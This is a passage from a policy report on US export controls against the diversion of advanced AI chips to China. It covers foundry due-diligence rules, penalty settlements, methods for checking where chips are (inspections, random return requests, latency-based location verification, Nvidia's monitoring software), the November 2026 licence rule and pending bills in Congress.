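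A foundry makes chips from someone else's design and may have little idea what they are for. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that a designer can lie about a chip's performance, that contracts may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The foundry may also send unfinished chips to a separate packaging company, which can combine several weak ones into a product that exceeds the limits.

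Since 2023, BIS had warned foundries to treat products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, so a designer could exceed them without triggering the red flag.

The 2025 rule uses facts that are harder to fake. If a logic chip uses an advanced manufacturing process, roughly the "16/14-nanometre" generation or newer, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry knows which process it used, so the customer cannot lie about that. There are three main ways to overcome the presumption:

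- The designer is on a list BIS has approved, or meets the rule's criteria for an "authorized" designer.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The limit rises in later years for products without high-bandwidth memory.)
- A packaging company on another BIS list confirms the same thing.

Foundries also have to report to BIS on sales involving newer designers that have not yet gone through full approval.

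The foundry rule is aimed at companies like Sophgo, which could order custom AI chips and pass them on. It does little about smuggled Nvidia servers, since Nvidia is an approved designer and its best chips are clearly controlled. But it shows that BIS is willing to put the burden of proof on the industry when customers' statements have turned out to be unreliable. It is harder to say whether server sellers should carry a similar burden, because a foundry can count the transistors in its own product, while a server seller has to find out about another company's owners and plans.

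The burden on foundries grew in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS cut back the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and the effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times called the packaging route a "fast track" that Washington had largely closed. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) wrote that the change was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through paper companies in other countries, and that it could hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging firms.

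The change burdens honest small designers, who have to become authorized or wait for a licence while their larger competitors continue as before. The argument for it is that a shell company in Singapore could otherwise hire a reputable packaging firm, which would truthfully confirm the transistor count without knowing who was behind the order.

### What companies have paid for

The largest penalties so far have come from sales to buyers whose identity was known to at least some of the seller's staff.

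Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives between 2020 and 2021, after its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate knew who the customer was but had concluded that the foreign direct product rule for Huawei did not cover its foreign-made drives. BIS disagreed, and it did not need to prove that Seagate knew its interpretation was wrong.

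Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold about $45 million of technology to the National University of Defense Technology, a blacklisted military university, using an alias for the customer. According to the Justice Department, staff in China knew who the customer really was, and the head of sales there warned colleagues to use the alias when writing in English.

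The Cadence case shows why a company cannot leave knowledge about its customers solely with its local sales staff. A compliance officer in California who searched the blacklist for the alias would have found nothing. The employees who could have corrected the mistake hid it, and the company was still criminally liable.

In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC, the blacklisted Chinese chipmaker. Applied Materials had sent the machines, worth about $126 million, to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to China without the required licences. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most BIS could impose. As with Seagate, BIS did not have to show that smugglers were involved or that anyone had lied about the customer.

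Cadence paid about three times the value of the sales in question, Applied Materials twice, and Seagate a little over a quarter. Cadence's figure includes a criminal penalty, so the three are not fully comparable, but they suggest that BIS has become less willing to let a large company treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

A company that discovers a possible violation can reduce its penalty by voluntarily reporting it to BIS. To get this credit, it has to report before the government learns the same thing from another source and opens an inquiry. BIS also counts a deliberate decision to hide a significant apparent violation against the company. A server maker with doubts about an old Malaysian order therefore has good reason to investigate quickly, though it may worry about uncovering a violation BIS would never have found.

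None of these companies had sold honestly to a buyer that later sent the goods to China without the seller's knowledge. The settlements therefore give little indication of how BIS would treat a seller like Hao Global's supplier, which may have faced red flags but has not been accused of knowing about the diversion. To penalise such a company for the diversion, BIS would have to prove conscious disregard or wilful avoidance from the seller's own records, or persuade a court to extend the FedEx ruling to a company that sold the goods but did not carry them.

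## Which checks can tell whether chips are still where they were sold

Even an exporter that asks every question the law expects before a sale usually loses track of the chips once the buyer has them. Avellar and Grunewald compared ten checks that they think the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters or outside auditors could start using within about a year. The table covers the seven that deal with where chips are or who is buying them.

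| Check | What it can reveal | Who can do it | Main cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Quantities, names or destinations that do not match | Exporter, auditor, BIS | Staff time | Low |
| Ownership research | A hidden parent company, before the sale | Exporter, auditor | Staff time, company databases | Medium |
| Site inspection | Missing or fake servers on the day of the visit | BIS, auditor | Travel, skilled staff | High |
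| Fixed cameras | Removal of servers from a filmed room | BIS, auditor | Secure cameras | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Missing servers on the day of the call | BIS, auditor | Staff time | Medium |
| Random return requests | Chips that have left the country | BIS, auditor | Registry, storage, shipping | High |
| Location verification | Running chips outside the expected area | Chip maker, with the exporter or owner | $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | High |

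A "high" rating means that even a well-funded buyer with state backing would find the check difficult to evade. A sophisticated smuggler could get round a "medium" check, and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" check alone. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement and do not come from tests. They also do not measure how many sites a check can cover, which matters for site inspection because BIS has few officers abroad.

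The three checks missing from the table examine whether a seller vetted its customers properly, whether a buyer's declared use fits its business, and how much computing power a cloud company supplied to each renter.

### Documents and owners

An auditor can trace documents by picking some chips at random and following their records from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor compares the licence, invoice and export filing with the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's records. In the Houston case, someone with both the sales records and the export filings could have seen that Hao Global had bought Nvidia chips but the filings described "adapters".

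It is hard to get both sets of records. An American auditor may have no right to see those a Malaysian reseller keeps in Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use tracing mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. That would miss many of the known schemes, which relied on resellers and front companies. A buyer can also forge the documents.

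Ownership research takes place before the sale. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to collect the names of the buyer's owners, their shareholdings, the directors and the address where the chips will run, and check them against company registers and government blacklists. Commercial services such as WireScreen can automate much of this, but they can find only links that are in their data.

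This research cannot show that a server left Johor six months after delivery, but it is the only check in the table that could identify a Singapore company with a hidden parent in Shenzhen if the company never moves its servers.

### Inspectors and cameras

Before a good site inspection, the data centre sends the inspectors a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks, its delivery records and the names of the people who will meet them. The inspectors then choose chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the list. Avellar and Grunewald add that, because of the staged inspections alleged in the Super Micro case, inspectors should also look for tampered labels, check their hosts' identities and make sure the equipment works.

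Attestation is a stronger test than reading labels. Inspectors switch on the chip, and it uses a secret key that the manufacturer built into it to confirm its identity. This takes longer, so inspectors could check the labels on many chips and use attestation on some of them.

Inspectors may learn something even without a reliable list of what should be in the building, because a site with room for 200 servers cannot hold 2,000. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

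Video is cheaper. One option is to install fixed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does to watch nuclear material. Each camera would have a built-in certificate to identify its footage and would be in view of another camera, which would record any tampering. The IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the closest product they found records everything an inspector would need.

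The other option is a live video tour, in which an employee carries a camera and follows an auditor's instructions, such as showing a particular rack or holding up a code. Unpredictable requests make it harder to pass off a recording as live, but software that generates convincing live video is a growing threat to both methods.

Inspections and cameras also cover only the places someone chooses to check. Before 1991, the IAEA focused its inspections on facilities that Iraq had declared, which helps explain why it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, a camera in a declared data centre cannot show chips held in a warehouse that the buyer never mentioned.

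### Asking for a chip back

BIS could check chips without a site visit by having owners send in a random sample. It would choose serial numbers and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. If a chip did not arrive, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

A few requests can reveal a large diversion. If a fraction *f* of a buyer's chips is missing, each request has a probability of 1 − *f* of picking a chip that is still there. The probability that all *n* requests do so is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the probability of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

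Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported, or 37 per cent. Nvidia disputes that they are missing. If they were, a request to see ten of the imported chips, chosen at random, would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

| Share of chips gone | Chance of detection with 10 requests | With 59 requests | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
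|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 99% | Almost 100% | 7 |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 |

The number of requests needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. Fifty-nine are enough to detect a 5 per cent loss from 5,000 chips or from 50,000. The same arithmetic applies when an inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip running.

These figures assume that BIS has a complete list of the buyer's chips, that the buyer cannot predict which ones BIS will ask for, and that the buyer cannot produce a missing chip or pass off another in its place. The deadline must also be shorter than the time needed to bring a chip back from abroad. The requests must be independent of each other too. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so asking for all eight chips in one server would reveal little more than asking for one.

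The calculation also assumes that honest owners always respond in time. If they missed 2 per cent of deadlines because of customs delays or mistakes, an honest owner who received 59 requests would have a 70 per cent chance of missing at least one. A single missed deadline therefore justifies further investigation but does not prove smuggling.

Avellar and Grunewald expect the requests to add little work for data centres, because operators already replace chips that fail. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace nine a year. Ten requests would more than double the number its staff had to remove, and 59 would be more than six times the usual number. Removing 59 would affect only 3 per cent of the chips, and BIS could lend replacements, but it is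 more than the small addition they describe.

BIS would have more to set up than the data centres would. It has no central registry of who owns which chip, and resellers and foreign governments would have to help keep one up to date. Embassies would need secure storage and people who could recognise a fake. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

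CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, preferred location verification and physical inspections to both mail-in checks and video. It judged methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, which may partly explain its disagreement with Avellar and Grunewald. A returned chip is hard to fake, which matters most to them, but each request shows where only one chip is on one occasion, and repeating the check means shipping more chips.

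### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification can check thousands of chips in a day without anyone touching them. The usual proposal relies on "landmark" servers, trusted computers at known locations. The server sends a chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. The server then checks the signature to confirm which chip answered and measures how long the reply took.

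No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate in *5G CATS* that each millisecond of reply time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance.

Suppose a chip that is meant to be in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds. If the signal travels through fibre, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres from Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 600 kilometres. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds by fibre, so the chip is not in China.

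A slow reply is much less informative. If the same chip took 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the server, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. Even without tampering, replies are often slower than the theoretical minimum because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delays. A chip maker therefore needs servers close to where the chips should be.

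The method is harder to use near China's borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a server in the same city within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was not in China.

Replies from several servers can narrow down a chip's location. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building, though it might not distinguish Singapore from the nearest parts of Johor. Satellite navigation is more precise, but its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

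### What location verification costs and misses

The proposal comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for IAPS, a Washington think tank. Avellar and Grunewald cite the report for a cost of under $1 million to develop the firmware, the software built into the chip, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari cites the same report for a much lower figure, under $1 million for set-up and maintenance over several years, with several dozen servers.

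The higher figure is safer for planning, and it is still small. If the servers cost $12.5 million a year and covered a million chips, the annual cost would be $12.50 per chip, compared with a chip price of $30,000 or more. These figures exclude the cost of investigators needed to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects the overall cost to be "feasible but non-trivial".

The main gap is that a chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected to a network. The method can't track chips while they are being flown or stored in a warehouse, which is when many of the alleged diversions took place. Honest buyers may leave servers in their boxes for months, so a regulator that treated every chip that didn't respond as smuggled would accuse many of them, while one that waited six months would give smugglers plenty of time.

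American officials have also secretly put tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices help officials follow chips in transit, but only in shipments they already suspect.

Silence would be more useful if owners were required to respond. CNAS proposed that BIS require importers, as a condition of receiving chips, to prove periodically that the chips are not in China. If an owner could no longer do so, BIS would know which chips to look for and could use sales records to trace who had handled them. This would work best for future sales, because the requirement would be harder to impose on buyers who already have their chips, and people holding chips already smuggled into China are unlikely to report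 voluntarily.

An owner with enough skill and money may also be able to interfere with the timing or with the chip's proof of identity. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the secret keys may be vulnerable to an adversary with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying chips by small differences in the hardware instead, and their method was up to 100 per cent accurate in small-scale tests. It is unclear whether it would work as well on hundreds of thousands of chips.

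CSET believes that people have paid too little attention to such weaknesses, but it still prefers a centralised system of location checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Avellar and Grunewald similarly think location checks should come first, followed by a video call or a visit when something looks wrong. Location checks may be most useful to BIS for deciding which data centres to visit.

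CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, so that BIS could see which ones work before making any compulsory. It also wants a single organisation to keep track of where each chip should be, even after a resale. Otherwise a distributor, a reseller and a data centre could each assume one of the others was responsible.

### Nvidia's own software

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Engineers had already demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100.

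That December, according to TechInformed, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in, partly from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia announced the software as an optional service that customers would install themselves, mainly to monitor temperature, power use and faults. It released the service, called Fleet Intelligence, for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

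No customer had to use the software until November, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to do so. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software will verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date, Voltgrid News reported.

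The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but it might not cover an estate agency in Florida, a university in Thailand or a manufacturer in Malaysia that buys servers for its own use. Smugglers could therefore pose as ordinary businesses and buy servers without having to run the software, unless Nvidia or the server maker extends the requirement to such buyers.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

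The software can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but Nvidia offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Without attestation, Nvidia has weaker evidence that a report comes from the chip it names. The H100 demonstration suggests that this is a limit of Nvidia's service, not of the chips. The gap matters because H100s and H200s appear in several of the criminal cases, and many customers will run them for years.

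The customer also controls the computer and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can disable or remove the software. Nvidia would presumably notice if a whole data centre stopped reporting, and it could refuse to sell the customer more chips. That threat is powerful against a company that wants to keep growing, but much weaker against one that never planned to order again.

Nvidia has been more cautious in public about whether chips can be tracked than it reportedly was in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking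 Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia requires some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which makes it difficult to argue that the basic idea cannot work.

### Backdoors, privacy and trust

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, the company's chip for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Nvidia denied that its products contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*.

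When Nvidia announced its monitoring software that December, it repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. According to Vietnam Star, Nvidia told CNBC that nobody could use the software to disable a chip. Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install, so outsiders can check what it collects. The chip's circuits are harder for them to inspect, so a government that suspects hidden features still has some reason to ask about them.

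Measuring how quickly a chip replies does not require the power to switch it off, but customers have reason to worry that the checks could lead to that power. IAPS noted in its original proposal that regulators might eventually be able to lock or slow down chips in prohibited places. Ansari thinks many countries would not accept one government holding that power. A Malaysian bank that accepts location checks might reasonably want a guarantee that the chip maker will not add an off switch later.

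Supporters of the bill in Congress reply that location checks are nothing like the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device built so that the American government could read messages. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

That answers much of the privacy objection to the bill, but not all of the objection to Nvidia's programme. Nvidia expects BIS to audit the results, and Fleet Intelligence also records how heavily a customer uses its chips, how much power they draw and what errors occur, which a competitor or foreign government might find valuable. A system built only to verify location would need little more than the chip's identity and its reply time, so BIS could ask for only those and let the customer keep the rest.

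Another objection is that controls built into chips could hurt American sales. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology. Customers who feared surveillance might buy from Huawei instead. But for now, most buyers outside China would give up better chips and familiar software by switching, and many already install Nvidia's monitoring tools for their own purposes. The risk is greater if Washington requires more than location checks.

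Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible on a large scale and that knowing a chip's location is of little use without knowing who is using it. The first claim looks weaker now that Nvidia has connected more than 100,000 chips to its software, though a much larger system could bring new problems. The second claim is correct, because a server in Singapore would have the same reply time whether it was used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China.

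### Outside auditors and who pays them

BIS has too few staff to do most of these checks itself, and exporters have a financial interest in the result. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that BIS accredit private auditors. No such system exists yet, although BIS already relies on independent laboratories to test samples of H200s before the chips are shipped to China.

An accredited auditor could inspect data centres, run video tours and review how exporters had vetted their customers. An exporter might need an auditor's report on any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year. The report would follow a standard format and list the buyer's owners, the sites where it would use the chips, any red flags and how the exporter had resolved them. BIS software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find customers with no report. Officials would then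 read the high-risk reports.

This would greatly increase the number of sites visited, and the auditors could hire people in Malaysia who know the local companies and speak the language. The auditors would have no more power than BIS to enter a building without permission, but an exporter could refuse to sell to a customer that would not let them in.

One weakness of an audit is that the exporter would probably choose and pay the auditor. An auditor that reported missing servers could lead its client to lose a large customer and face a penalty, and the client might hire somebody else the next year. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that Steven Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

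BIS could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund to which all exporters contributed. Exporters would still pay for the audits, but an auditor would no longer depend on pleasing a particular client. BIS could also withdraw accreditation from auditors that missed obvious problems, though it would have to repeat some of their audits to identify them. If one in twenty of an auditor's reports were false, BIS would have to repeat 59 of its audits to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, assuming the repeat visit always exposed the error. Ten repeats would give only a 40 per cent chance, so the penalty for being caught would have to be severe.

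Location verification has a similar conflict of interest. Nvidia runs the servers that estimate where its customers' chips are, and it earns money from selling those customers more chips. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers instead. Nvidia would still have to build the necessary functions into its chips, but the independent organisation would also know when a customer's chips stopped responding.

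## The November 2026 licence rule and the bills in Congress

Until 19 November 2026, no government office reviewed most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia before the goods left. The seller assessed the buyer, and BIS investigated afterwards if it became suspicious. A new rule requires sellers to get BIS's approval before shipping these chips to most buyers in Malaysia and four other countries. It also restricts data centres worldwide that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

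The rule is an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented on it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it runs to 132 pages and that the Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then amend the rule.

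The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen that happen. BIS staff will still have to process the licence applications.

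The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". This follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which changed the official term. An "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, and the term does not imply that anyone has built a machine more intelligent than humans.

### Licences for five countries

A seller now needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer the chips within any of these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three wider groups of countries and gives some shipments already on their way a conditional 30-day grace period.

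Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the sales, which Stan says it must do monthly. An American cloud company can therefore buy chips for a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to wait for BIS to approve one. The exemption doesn't help a Chinese company's American subsidiary, because the 2023 headquarters rule still applies to it abroad.

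American courts can reach the managers and records of American companies, which is a reasonable argument for treating those companies differently. But Janford Realtor and Hao Global were also American. A shell company in Texas could set up an office in Kuala Lumpur and ask a server maker to treat it as an exempt buyer. The monthly report would give BIS the buyer's name, though possibly after the servers had arrived.

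### Renting more than 760 H100s

The second part of the rule applies to data centres in every country. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, elsewhere in Country Group D:5, or in Macau. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. For the faster B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, the threshold is about 333 chips, or 42 servers.

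This limit is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train the largest models. In the Indonesian deal of 2024, a Shanghai start-up reportedly rented capacity in 32 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each. Under the new rule, it could use at most four of those racks without crossing the threshold.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and work as one. A cloud company therefore cannot avoid the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of ten connected buildings. It could still use ten unconnected buildings, which would be poor for training one large model but good enough for running finished models for customers. The law firm suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and how BIS combines sites.

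The rule also covers changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips for Malaysian customers needs a licence if it later provides Chinese companies with more than the threshold, even if it acquired the chips second-hand. A foreign manufacturer cannot rely on the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content if it knows the chips are going to such a data centre.

Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Johnson describes the 90 days as a deadline for companies with pending chip sales, but the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to these data centres. Losing access to new chips would seriously hurt a cloud company that wants to grow, but would matter less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

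BIS will consider licences to rent chips to China case by case, whereas a Chinese company that tries to buy a Blackwell faces a presumption of denial. The rule is therefore less strict than McGuire's description of it as prohibiting China from renting large quantities of the chips it cannot buy. How much renting will stop depends on decisions BIS has yet to make.

The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. But a customer can use the same chips to run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night. To rely on the exemption, a data centre operator needs to know both who a Chinese customer is and what they are running, and customers may have good commercial reasons to keep their work private.

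### What "robust due diligence" adds

BIS's older guidance lets a seller rely on what a customer says until something looks suspicious. The November rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers to comply with the new control on data centres. They must check whether anyone in China or the other listed places directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

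An exporter can no longer wait for a red flag before asking a cloud company who will rent the chips. For example, a server maker might sell to a new operator in Japan, where the five-country requirement does not apply. Under the older guidance, if nothing about the order seemed odd, the server maker could accept a signed statement of how the servers would be used. Now it should also find out whether the operator has Chinese customers, how much capacity they will take and who is behind them. The operator has to make similar inquiries about its renters. This makes more sense than leaving all the checks to the server maker, because the operator signs the rental contracts.

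An exporter that checks only a buyer's share register has not checked who controls the buyer. The Shenzhen backer of the Singapore company imagined earlier, for example, might hold no shares.

The rule's summary does not list the documents that would make an inquiry robust. Liability under the data-centre control still depends on the seller's "knowledge", so a careful seller that was deceived by a customer should have a good defence, while one that asked nothing would find it much harder to deny that it had avoided the facts. The rule probably makes ignorance a less convincing excuse without requiring sellers to guarantee that their customers are honest.

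For the five countries, the seller needs a licence however confident it is about the buyer, and it includes what it learns from its inquiry in the application.

### Three bills in the defence package

A later administration could withdraw the November rule, as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. Members of Congress have therefore tried to put some controls into law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

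In July, Senate negotiators planned to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, to the package, according to *Tech* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. The bills' prospects improved after the Megaspeed scandal. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November that three chip measures were candidates for the final package.

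On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that the full text could appear within days. On 5 December McGuire still said the bills would likely pass by the end of the year. None of them is law yet, and their details may differ from the versions approved in committee.

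### The Chip Security Act

This bill, sponsored by Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, would require exported chips to come with some way to check whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Huizenga's office.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The examples include periodic audits at the buyer's site.

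An earlier version from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before a chip went abroad. Rehman reads the later text as letting Commerce choose audits instead. Supporters still present the bill as a location-verification measure, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in a statement that the bill would put that part of the White House's AI Action Plan into effect. Whether the bill does so will depend partly on what Commerce chooses.

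Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. The worry is fair, since cameras in the Super Micro case recorded people preparing replicas the day before a government inspection. But the quoted wording does not prevent Commerce from insisting on audits at short notice. She also complains that a year is too long and that the version introduced in May 2025 had shorter deadlines. A chip maker with working software could move faster, though Commerce would still need time to write standards and find out how the mechanism performs on other companies' chips.

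The bill's August 2025 text also gave Commerce a year to impose a duty to notify on companies with export licences, and the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* says chipmakers would have to report potential diversion to restricted users. Currently, an exporter that learns of diversion "may" tell BIS. Under a duty to report, Nvidia could not have put a customer on its "no sell" list over suspected diversion and kept the reason to itself.

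If Commerce makes the mechanism a condition of export, a seller that ships a chip without it will face the ordinary penalties for export violations. The passages Rehman quotes contain no penalty for Commerce if it misses its deadline. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, a small sum even for BIS. Chip makers' costs would be additional.

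### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act mainly concerns which chip sales to China the government may approve. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it eleven days after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. Mast wanted Congress to oversee chip sales "just as it does with arms sales", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, Lawfare reported.

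According to FDD Action (2026), a group that endorsed the bill, Commerce would send each proposed licence to Congress and wait 30 days. Congress could block the licence by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would normally need a two-thirds majority in each house to stop a sale the president wanted.

The original bill would have gone beyond review by cancelling existing licences and imposing a blanket denial until the administration submitted a new national security strategy, according to Tom's Hardware. It also exempted any "Trusted United States Person", meaning an American company that met conditions on security, ownership, sourcing and audits, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*.

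By December, the best-known provision was a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Commerce could not license these sales during that time, and selling without a licence would violate the EAR, as it does now. Blackwells already face a presumption of denial, so the immediate change would be small. The ban would mainly stop the administration from reversing that policy, as it did with the H20 and H200.

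It would not help anyone find a smuggled server. Chinese companies that want Blackwell chips would still have reason to smuggle them or rent them abroad.

### A reward for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a programme at BIS to give whistleblowers incentives to report illegal exports. It passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Mark Warner's office. To become law, it would also have to pass the House, and it was not one of the three bills named for the defence package in July.

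BIS would have to run the programme, but employees would not have to report anything. A reward programme suits chip smuggling because several of the known schemes involved people who could see that something was wrong, such as the logistics representative in New Jersey and Super Micro's compliance staff. A reward might have persuaded one of them to call BIS before the servers left. It could also attract many useless tips, which BIS would need investigators to sort.

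| Measure | Who must act | By when | If they do not | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November rule, five countries | Seller: get a licence, or report exempt sales | Since 19 November 2026 | Penalties under the EAR | In force |
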